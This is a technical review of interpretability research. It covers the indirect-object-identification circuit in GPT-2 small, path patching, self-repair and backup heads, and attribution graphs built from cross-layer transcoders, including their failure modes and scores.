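| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | From "to", mostly to the names | Replace the name movers when someone removes them |

In the IOI circuit, later heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to where "John" first appeared. This is an unusual use of induction heads. The one in the "Dursley" example copies the token it attends to, which in the IOI sentence would mean predicting "went" after the second "John".

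### Path patching

If a researcher patches a head in the usual way, everything after it changes too, so the result doesn't show whether the head acts on the output directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these cases. To measure the direct influence of a head on some receiver, they

1. run the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, and store every head's output;
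2. run the original prompt again with all heads frozen at their original outputs, except that the head under study gets its output from the other version, and record what the receiver would now read;
3. run the original prompt a last time with that recorded input at the receiver, let everything after it recompute, and measure the change in the logit difference.

The receiver can be the final residual stream, or only the query, key or value input of a particular head, so the method can distinguish the three kinds of composition. Step 2 recomputes the MLP layers, so a path through them still counts as direct.

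Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits and found that patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. To check that the first three heads copy names in general, they took the residual stream at a name's position, multiplied it by each head's OV matrix and unembedded the result. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

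The next step was to explain why these heads attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Path patching into the name movers' queries identified the four S-inhibition heads, and patching all four shifted the name movers' attention towards the first "John". Patching into the S-inhibition heads' values identified duplicate-token and induction heads at the second "John", and patching into the induction heads' keys identified the previous-token heads. Patching into the S-inhibition heads' keys identified three more heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9), which had less distinct attention patterns.

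This account explains the name movers' attention in terms of what earlier heads write, a step missing from many circuit analyses. But Wang and colleagues say they do not understand the S-inhibition heads' attention patterns. They also didn't use the weights to check that duplicate-token heads copy positions, or work out how induction heads produce a pointer.

### What the S-inhibition heads pass on

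The S-inhibition heads' output contains two signals. A token signal identifies the repeated name and makes the name movers avoid it wherever it occurs. A position signal makes them avoid the place where the repeated name first stood, whichever name is there. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues ran prompts with other names or with the names swapped, and patched the four heads' outputs from those runs into the original run. The results roughly fit

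$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{tok}},$$

where each $s$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $s_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for a random name. With both signals reversed, the model favoured "John" by 3.16, nearly as strongly as it had favoured "Mary".

Position thus has more than twice as much effect as the name itself. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, bases its reference account of the task on this regression. But the formula doesn't define "position". Wang and colleagues expected it to be mostly the distance between the two occurrences of "John". They lengthened the start of the prompt, and the logit difference hardly changed (3.57 instead of 3.56), which rules out absolute position. But they kept the distance between the two occurrences fixed, so the test could not show that distance matters. *Is This the Subspace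 You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the signal differently, as whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause.

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) used SAEs trained on attention layer outputs and found that the signal is mainly whether the repeated name came before or after the word "and". At the second "John", hundreds of layer 5 features fired at least once over 100 prompts, but only three lowered the logit difference by more than 0.2 on average when ablated. Two of these seem to fire on repeated names that had come before "and", and the third on those that had come after it. All three come mainly from induction head 5.5, whose attention pattern looks like ordinary induction in both cases.

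They then tested the idea without the SAEs. They replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from prompts that had different names and extra text at the start and between the two occurrences. Only the name's side of "and" stayed the same. This preserved 93% of the logit difference, on a scale where setting the outputs to zero counts as 0%. Changing nothing but "and" to "alongside" preserved only 43%. A signal that meant just "first name" or "second name" should have survived that change. However, 43% is well above zero, so the signal may not depend on "and" alone.

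The SAEs also showed that the name "S-inhibition" describes only one of the signal's two effects. The signal changes how much the name movers attend to the name after "and", lowering their attention if that name is "John" and raising it if it is "Mary". Along one path, from layer 5 through head 8.6 to name mover 9.9, eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variance in the attention scores.

Kissane and colleagues could not re-analyze the whole circuit this way. Replacing the real outputs with the SAEs' reconstructions roughly preserved the model's performance in layers 1 to 6 but noticeably lowered it in layers 0, 7 and 8. In later layers, the replacement raised the logit difference but moved the full output distribution far from the original. The re-analysis is therefore most reliable for the middle of the circuit.

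### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. Let $M$ be the model, $C$ the circuit and $F$ the average logit difference. To compute $F(C)$, they knock out every head outside the circuit by replacing its output with the head's average output over prompts that use the same template but three unrelated names.

The faithfulness test measures how close the circuit's logit difference, $F(C)$, is to the full model's, $F(M)$. $F(M)$ is 3.56 and $F(C)$ is 0.46 lower, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's logit difference.

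The completeness test removes the same components from the circuit and from the model, and compares what is left. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the incompleteness score

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

should be small. This exposes a faithful circuit that covers only one of two redundant mechanisms. If $K$ is that whole circuit, nothing remains on the left, while the model on the right still solves the task with the other mechanism.

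The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only some of them. Ten random subsets and the seven classes all gave small scores. They then built subsets one head at a time to maximize the score, and some reached 3.09, not far below the model's logit difference. One of these subsets contains two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head (9.6, 9.9, 5.5, 5.8 and 2.2). Because the subsets mix classes, Wang and colleagues could not tell from them what the circuit lacks.

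They also tested a naive circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads, the negative heads and the three blurry ones. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's. When heads were removed at random or by class, the smaller circuit proved less complete, but the worst subsets found by the greedy search were about equally bad for both. A circuit with half the heads can score better on faithfulness, partly because it leaves out heads that lower the right answer's logit.

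The minimality test checks that the circuit contains nothing superfluous. For each head $v$ there should be some subset $K$ for which

$$\big|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\big|$$

is large. Every head passed, in the sense of changing the logit difference by at least 1% of 3.56. Duplicate-token head 0.1 changed it by 37%, while two backup heads only just reached 1%. The absolute value hides an oddity as well. After the removal of the other two name movers, removing the third, 9.6, raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. The test shows that a head has some effect, and leaves open whether the effect matches the role in the table.

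The explanation is much less complete for prompts outside the templates. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeats the other name, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the second mention of "John". The model then wrongly preferred "John" 23% of the time. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. This fits a circuit that relies on detecting duplicates, but the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis does not cover. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% on its own IOI prompts. An explanation of the average logit difference doesn't show which individual prompts the model gets wrong.

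### How the choice of ablation affects the scores

The 87% figure applies to one way of knocking out heads. Wang and colleagues first tried setting outputs to zero and got noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant. Replacing a head's output with its average keeps that constant, but the result then depends on which prompts are used for the average. An average over IOI prompts would still contain the information that a name occurs twice, which is part of what the circuit has to work out. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with three different names, separately for each template so that the knocked-out heads would still carry the grammar of the sentence.

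The score also includes the contribution of every MLP layer, because the researchers left those layers running. Knocking out any single MLP layer other than the first did little damage, but knocking out all of them except the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, meaning that the wrong name got the higher logit. The later MLP layers are therefore necessary as a group, although none of them has a role in the circuit as described.

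Measured faithfulness also depends on the metric. Since $F$ is an average, a circuit that overshoots on some prompts and undershoots on others can look faithful, and a comparison of two logits ignores the rest of the vocabulary. Later researchers have used the KL divergence, which compares the whole output distributions, or the share of correct answers. These measures can change in opposite directions, as in Kissane and colleagues' result for the later layers, where the logit difference improved while the distribution got worse.

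### Backup heads and self-repair

After finding the three name movers, Wang and colleagues knocked them all out to see whether they had missed any copies. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Path patching in the model without them showed that other heads had largely replaced them. The researchers added the eight most influential of these heads to the circuit, using a cut-off they admit was arbitrary. Four of the eight resemble name movers in the intact model too, but the others behave differently, including one that attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit.

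Wang and colleagues guessed that the effect was caused by dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so might encourage redundancy. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) then reported the same effect in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. Ablating one attention layer in the middle of the model made a later one contribute more to the answer. The effect therefore doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

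McGrath and colleagues also compared two measures of a layer's importance: how much it adds directly to the logit of the model's top answer, and how much that logit falls when they ablate the layer. On prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays, the direct contribution was usually larger than the fall, and the two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers. One would expect the fall to be at least as large, since ablation may also damage later layers that depend on the output.

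Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replace a head's output with one from unrelated text and define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to that logit, and the logit falls by only 0.2 after the replacement, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. They found self-repair on ordinary text in several model families, in many heads in later layers. The repair was usually partial and varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head.

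Some of this compensation comes from normalisation rather than from a later head doing the same job. Before unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. A head that favours the right answer usually points in much the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies every remaining contribution. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

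Changes in the scaling factor are another reason the choice of ablation matters. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, the factor shrank on 91% of the tokens tested when the head's output was replaced with output from other text, and on 100% when it was replaced with zero. Zero ablation could raise the correct logit even though the head had been helping. Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing the scaling factor or avoiding zero ablation.

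Repair can also happen because removing a component removes a cancellation. Suppose an early head adds $x$ to a logit and a later component subtracts $0.7x$ in response. Removing the early head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by $0.3x$ instead of $x$. Rushing and Nanda traced much of the repair in final MLP layers to a few neurons of this kind, which differ from prompt to prompt. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions, so these few don't fully explain the repair.

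The negative name movers cancel in a similar way. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads hedge the model's predictions to avoid large losses when it is wrong. McDougall and colleagues later described their behaviour as copy suppression, in which the heads lower a token's logit when the token appeared earlier in the text and the model is about to predict it. According to Rushing and Nanda, this partly explains self-repair on IOI. Without the name movers the prediction is weaker, so the negative heads subtract less from it. Wang and colleagues had already seen this change, and found that head 10.7 even became slightly helpful.

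Layers can also partly cancel each other's output when nothing has been ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers write to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they scaled one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Ablating a layer in such a model should therefore also remove part of the next layer's correction. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so this pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup heads.

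On more general text, Rushing and Nanda saw the backup heads move names without any ablation. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads moved names on IOI prompts too. Plausibly, both classes respond to the same cue, and the earlier heads normally remove or change it once they have written the answer. Rushing and Nanda connect this to the hypothesis that each layer refines a guess at the answer held in the residual stream. They also give evidence against applying the hypothesis to every head, since previous-token and induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair.

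Rushing and Nanda argue that partial repair shouldn't hide most of the important heads from researchers looking for circuits, because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest. On a narrow task, however, the repair can be nearly perfect. Someone who tested the three name movers only by removing them together would have concluded that they hardly matter.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Redundancy creates a problem even without self-repair. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues describe it in terms of logic gates. Suppose two heads feed a later component. In an OR gate, either head is enough to activate it. In an AND gate, both are necessary. In an ADDER gate, their contributions add up. Chen and colleagues built all three in a toy one-layer transformer, with these outputs:

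| Gate | Both heads active | One active | Neither active | Change when removing one | Change when restoring one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | 1 or 1.5 | 1 or 1.5 |

Most methods of finding circuits use noising, which starts from a normal run and replaces one output at a time with its value from a corrupted prompt. Denoising starts from the corrupted run and restores one normal output at a time. With two heads, both procedures end with one head active, but noising compares that state with a run where both are active, and denoising compares it with a run where neither is. Noising therefore misses an OR gate, because the remaining head is enough to produce the behavior, while denoising misses an AND gate, because the behavior needs both heads.

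The search procedure also affects what a method misses. Greedy methods remove connections one at a time and keep each removal that does no harm. If two heads form an OR gate, these methods discard whichever head they try first and keep the other, which then looks essential, so the result depends on the search order. Methods that estimate each connection's effect separately, with everything else intact, miss both heads.

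Chen and colleagues ran noising and denoising together and kept about the same number of connections from each. They labeled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. To check the labels on IOI, they removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing one connection into an OR gate had little effect. Removing a second connection added little to the damage from the first for AND gates, but added a lot for ADDER gates.

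They applied the combination to three existing search methods on GPT-2 small, using three tasks: IOI, predicting a later year, and matching words such as "themselves" to their subject. Removing the combined circuit hurt the model more than removing a circuit of the same size found by noising alone, at sizes from 100 to 5,000 connections. Faithfulness was about the same on average but clearly improved for the method based on separate estimates. The circuits also varied less between runs. For IOI circuits of 5,000 connections, the average number of differences between two runs fell by about 510 for one method, 127 for another and 15 for the third.

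The gates also fit the classes of heads that Wang and colleagues had described. OR gates almost always join heads of the same class, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. AND gates tend to join heads of different classes. For example, a name mover needs input from both S-inhibition and induction heads. ADDER gates contribute most to the output.

Chen and colleagues use a weaker test of completeness than Wang and colleagues did in 2022. They remove the entire circuit and check how badly the model does without it, whereas Wang and colleagues require the circuit and the model to match after any subset is removed. According to Chen and colleagues, a circuit with only one of the two heads in an AND gate can pass the weaker test, because removing that head disables the gate. They also acknowledge that it is hard to show directly that their circuits are better, because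 faithfulness hardly changes.

Restoring outputs also helps identify only heads that contributed to the answer in the normal run. A backup name mover contributes little while the name movers are intact, so putting its normal output into a corrupted run should reveal little. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by first knocking out the name movers, which they had to have already identified.

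## Attribution graphs with attention left out

Wang and colleagues built their IOI circuit entirely from attention heads and left out the later MLP layers, although the model needs them. *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, instead breaks the MLP layers up into features and takes the attention patterns as given, without explaining how they form. The researchers applied this method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

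### The cross-layer transcoder

Ordinary transcoders, one per MLP layer, give long and repetitive explanations because models often repeat the same work in several layers. One likely reason for the repetition is that the residual stream vector tends to get longer as layers add to it. Normalization then shrinks the relative contribution of earlier layers, so the model has to keep amplifying information that later layers use. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write to later layers as well as its own, so a single feature can represent the whole series of repeated steps.

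Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^{\ell}$ the output of that layer's MLP. The feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the predicted output $\hat y^{\ell}$ are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values alone. Training minimizes

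$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat y^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big),$$

where $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants, and $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ joins all the vectors that feature $i$ writes, one for each layer it writes to, into one long vector. The first term penalizes inaccurate predictions and the second penalizes active features.

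The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token on average, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active, and an error of 21.7%.

A simple test is to run the 18-layer model with the transcoder in place of all its MLP layers. This replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. That figure doesn't describe ordinary text, because the researchers used only prompts that the original model had completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which removes the easiest tokens. Errors also build up across layers. The transcoder learned from the original model's activations, but in the replacement model each layer reads a residual stream that earlier errors have changed.

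### From the transcoder to a graph

The researchers therefore build a separate local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, the scale factors used in normalization, and every MLP output. Then they

1. replace the MLP layers with the transcoder's features;
2. freeze the attention patterns and scale factors at their recorded values;
3. add a correction at every layer and token position, equal to the true MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction.

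On that prompt, the local replacement model exactly matches the original model's outputs. The corrections would guarantee this even if the transcoder had learned nothing, so the match is not evidence that the transcoder works well.

With attention and normalization frozen, features affect one another linearly, so the researchers can draw the attribution graph. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active features at each position, the likely outputs and the corrections, which they call error nodes. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to it stops there.

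The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\ell})^{\top} J_{\ell}\; e_t .$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^{\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction the target reads. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ adds up every route between them, whether it stays in the residual stream or passes through the OV circuits of attention heads. Suppose the source has activation 2, a head attends to its position with weight 0.5, and the head's OV circuit turns each unit of the source into 0.3 units of input to the target. This route contributes 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3. The incoming edges add up to the target's total input, and the target is active if this exceeds its threshold. The graph can trace why the source had an activation of 2, but not why the attention weight was 0.5.

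### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition shows what a graph can explain. There are only 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99, so the researchers could plot each feature's activity on all of them instead of guessing its meaning from a sample of texts.

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph shows several parallel paths that together promote the answer 95. On one path, a feature for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" activates features for sums that end in 5. On another, features for the approximate size of each number lead to a feature for sums around 92. A third path works at intermediate precision.

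The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a lookup table, and there is a reason why the model needs such entries. A feature's input is a sum of contributions from the two numbers, $f(x,y) = p(x) + q(y)$, and therefore

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4).$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active on both pairs on the left. But then at least one pair on the right must also exceed the threshold, even though neither adds up to 5. The model therefore can't detect a sum in one step and has to recognize particular combinations first.

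This argument assumes that the attention weights don't depend on the numbers. In the modulo-113 network they did depend on them, and two heads used this to multiply. An attribution graph would show the result of such a multiplication but not how the heads computed it.

To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of chosen features in the original model. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" made Haiku answer 98, which has the right tens digit but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. Reversing those for "ends in 9" gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92, so the researchers warn against overinterpreting the exact digits. Reversing the features for approximate size disrupted the size path but not the last-digit path.

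These tests are weaker than they look. The attention patterns were kept fixed in them too, so they couldn't detect effects that work by changing attention. The researchers also point out that the tests confirm a direct edge almost automatically, because the edge is computed from the same weights. Only the indirect effects further along test the graph. Setting a feature to zero often changed the answer too little, perhaps because the features capture only part of each mechanism, so the researchers had to set it to a negative value instead.

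When the researchers labeled arithmetic features from samples of text, they took the lookup feature for 6 and 9 to be a feature for sums ending in 5. They expect to make worse mistakes with subjects less clear-cut than arithmetic.

### Prompts the graphs don't explain

Where attention does the important work, the graph can be nearly useless. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but nothing shows that the model picked out this token because "Aunt" came before it. The 2021 analysis of induction heads had explained exactly this step, and the researchers concede that their method may be a step backwards in such cases. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph shows the model copying the letter B from the right option but not how it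 knew that the option was right. (Kamath and colleagues later added attention to the graphs.)

Error nodes can also hide the explanation. Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

The graphs also include only active features, but an answer may depend on a feature that has been suppressed. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which familiar names suppress. To explain why it made up an answer, we need to know why these features were inactive. The researchers found the features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin.

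Even a successful graph is too large to read, because a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The researchers prune it by keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine out of ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. They compared several pruning settings on one prompt that asks for an acronym. The completeness score, defined below, treats everything pruned as error.

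| Influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The published diagrams are simpler still, because the researchers group similar features by hand and show only the groups they find interesting. They leave out dull but necessary ones, such as "this is a math problem". They did not measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain.

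Anthropic's researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. The estimate is subjective, but it may be the most useful single figure about the method because it reflects errors, readability and the omission of attention together.

### Replacement and completeness scores

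Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. To compute them, one takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges entering each node so that they add up to one. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and the influence $B_{t,v}$ of a node $v$ on the output $t$ is the total strength of all paths from $v$ to $t$. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write the scores as

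$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e} B_{t,e}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}},$$

where $e$ runs over the token embeddings, $v$ over the features and the output itself (which has a weight of one), and $f_v$ is the share of $v$'s direct input that doesn't come from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that one can trace all the way back to the prompt without meeting an error node. The graph completeness score is an average over single steps.

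Suppose a chain runs from the prompt to feature 1, then to feature 2, then to the answer, and each step is 90% explained, with the other 10% coming from an error node. The completeness score is 0.9, because that is the explained share at every step. The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. With ten such steps, the completeness score would still be 0.9, but the replacement score would fall to about 0.35.

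Cross-layer transcoders outperform ordinary per-layer transcoders by much more on the replacement score than on the completeness score. For a prompt about contacting a patent examiner by telephone, the cross-layer graph scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while the per-layer graph scored 0.37 and 0.78. On another prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones, and a shorter path has fewer places for error to enter.

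Scores on open models are similar or higher. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reaches a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Zhuo and colleagues compared ways of deciding which features may be active in a larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base. Their method, Cross-Layer TopK, ranks a token's features across all 36 layers and keeps the top 360, so harder layers can have more.

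| Method | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Top 10 in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Top features across layers and a batch of tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Cross-Layer TopK has the best scores, but the completeness scores hardly differ. JumpReLU has the second-best replacement score despite having the worst reconstruction. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which give influence more paths that bypass the error nodes. A graph can therefore score higher because it has more features, even though this leaves more for someone to interpret.

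The choice of prompts also matters. Zhuo and colleagues scored 100 prompts and, among other conditions, excluded any whose next token had already appeared in the prompt. This is a reasonable way to avoid trivial predictions, but it also removes cases like "Aunt Sally", where frozen attention leaves out the most.

Neither score would reflect that gap, because both count an edge through an attention head as explained, regardless of why the head attends where it does. They also don't measure whether anyone understands the features. If every MLP neuron were a node, there would be no error nodes and both scores would be 1, but nobody could read the graph.

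### Virtual weights and interference

The researchers would prefer connections that hold on every prompt, and part of each edge does. If one follows only the direct route through the residual stream and ignores attention, the connection between two features is a fixed number, which they call a virtual weight:

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\ell}\Big)\cdot e_t .$$

On any prompt, this route contributes $a_s V_{st}$ to the target.

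Millions of features share one residual stream, so their directions overlap and nearly every pair has some virtual weight. Two features that are never active together can have a large virtual weight that has no effect on what the model does. This is called interference. When the researchers listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many led to features with no clear connection to games. They also checked a sample of features on about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. The researchers call this result suggestive, because a larger sample might have shown some of these pairs active together.

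To filter out interference, they multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active. They call the result the target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; V_{st} .$$

Suppose two sources have virtual weights of 5 and 1 to the same target. If the first is never active when the target is, its TWERA is 0. If the second has an activation of 2 whenever the target is active, its TWERA is 2, so it now ranks above the first. For the games feature, many more of the top connections made sense after this correction.

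TWERA only partly corrects for interference. A tiny virtual weight can still rank highly if its two features are often active together, so the ranking may reflect correlation more than connection. TWERA handles inhibition even less well, because a source that reliably switches its target off will rarely be active at the same time, and the connection is then discarded as interference. TWERA also leaves out every route through an attention head.

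The researchers found most connections between features hard to understand, except when they restricted the analysis to a narrow subject. Among the 2,931 features prominent on two-digit addition in the 18-layer model, most connections were interpretable and gave a more general version of the circuit for 36 + 59.

### Steps that the transcoder skips

A transcoder can predict the right outputs using a different computation from the model's. The Anthropic researchers tested for this by perturbing the original model and the local replacement model in the same way, with attention frozen in both. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged quickly over later layers, particularly in size.

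Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argue that part of the problem comes from how researchers train these transcoders. They built a toy model by hand to compute "(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)", where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. Its first MLP layer computes the two XORs and its second layer combines them. They then trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly without using any features in the second layer. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly, with one feature for each of the four inputs that make the expression true. A graph based on this transcoder would show one step where the model takes two. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same model recovered the second step.

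The training penalty encourages this. Once an early feature is active, letting it write to more layers adds little to the penalty, which depends on the length of all the feature's output vectors joined together. Four vectors of length 1 have a joint length of 2, while four separate features with one such vector each have a total length of 4. The penalty can therefore be lower when an early feature writes the result of a later step than when that step has its own feature.

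The scores don't reveal such a shortcut. In the toy model there is no reconstruction error, so both scores would be 1 even with the shortcut. In a real model, skipping a step shortens the path, which tends to raise the replacement score.

The evidence that this happens in language models is less direct. In a cross-layer transcoder that Lange and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had a similar number in every layer. In Qwen3-8B-Base, however, Zhuo and colleagues found the most active features in the middle layers, which are hardest to reconstruct. The early layers had more active features than their reconstruction difficulty would suggest, but the last layer had fewer than one per token, so the incentive to use early features seems to explain only part of the pattern.

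Lange and colleagues also compared per-layer and cross-layer graphs of how Gemma 2 2B recites the MIT software license, where "sell" follows "sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer graph had no such features and suggested pure memorization. Because the graphs disagree, at least one is misleading, but nobody knows the model's true circuit. Lange and colleagues accept that the extra structure may be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders, and earlier work had shown that these can be unfaithful too.

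One reader of the original post argued that a wrong circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy model on inputs other than true and false. Lange agreed that the test would be useful but replied that two procedures can give the same output for every input and still work differently, as repeated addition and long multiplication do. Another reader thought the license example might show only that one transcoder had missed one feature. Lange answered that the training penalty encourages transcoders to leave out features from the middle layers. A shortcut that always gives the right answer is enough for predicting behaviour, but not for checking whether a model carried out an intermediate step.

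*Circuit Tracing* had already reported a mild case. On a prompt that pairs capitals with countries, the per-layer graph showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, and the cross-layer graph did not. The researchers wanted their transcoder to collapse such chains because they make graphs hard to read. But a feature that persists through ten layers can look the same as one that skips them. According to Lange and colleagues, the cleanest way to tell them apart is to break the connection between the layers in the original model and see whether the behaviour still occurs.

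They also proposed adding up the lengths of each of a feature's output vectors, so that writing to four layers would be penalized four times as much as writing to one. They had not tried this, but a reader who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 models reported little change in the distribution of active features across layers.

### Neurons as an alternative

Because transcoders can introduce errors and shortcuts, the model's own neurons are a possible alternative. *Circuit Tracing* found neurons clearly worse than transcoders, but two papers from 2026 suggest the gap is smaller.

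*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares neurons with SAE features on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". Earlier comparisons often used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, each of which mixes all the layer's neurons. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better estimate of each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with SAE features. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb when the other neurons were fixed at their averages. Fixing those 200 instead almost eliminated the preference.

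A graph built from neurons needs no error nodes, because neurons are part of the model itself. But subject-verb agreement is a narrow task with fixed templates, and Arora and colleagues' method, like attribution graphs, freezes attention patterns when it estimates effects.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many transcoder features are copies of single neurons. They examined 13 openly available per-layer transcoders and looked for features that read and write in nearly the same directions as one neuron. Such features were rare in early layers but accounted for around half of all feature activity in late ones.

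The features that copy neurons also seem to be the most reliable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting values. Most of the features that appeared in both versions of a pair were copies of neurons. When the transcoders had a million features, only about 22,000 appeared in both, close to the 20,480 expected if each of the layer's neurons is counted twice, once for positive and once for negative activity. They also compared how the transcoder and the real layer respond to small changes in their input. The similarity was only about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, the same for the copies alone, and about 0.05 for the other features alone.

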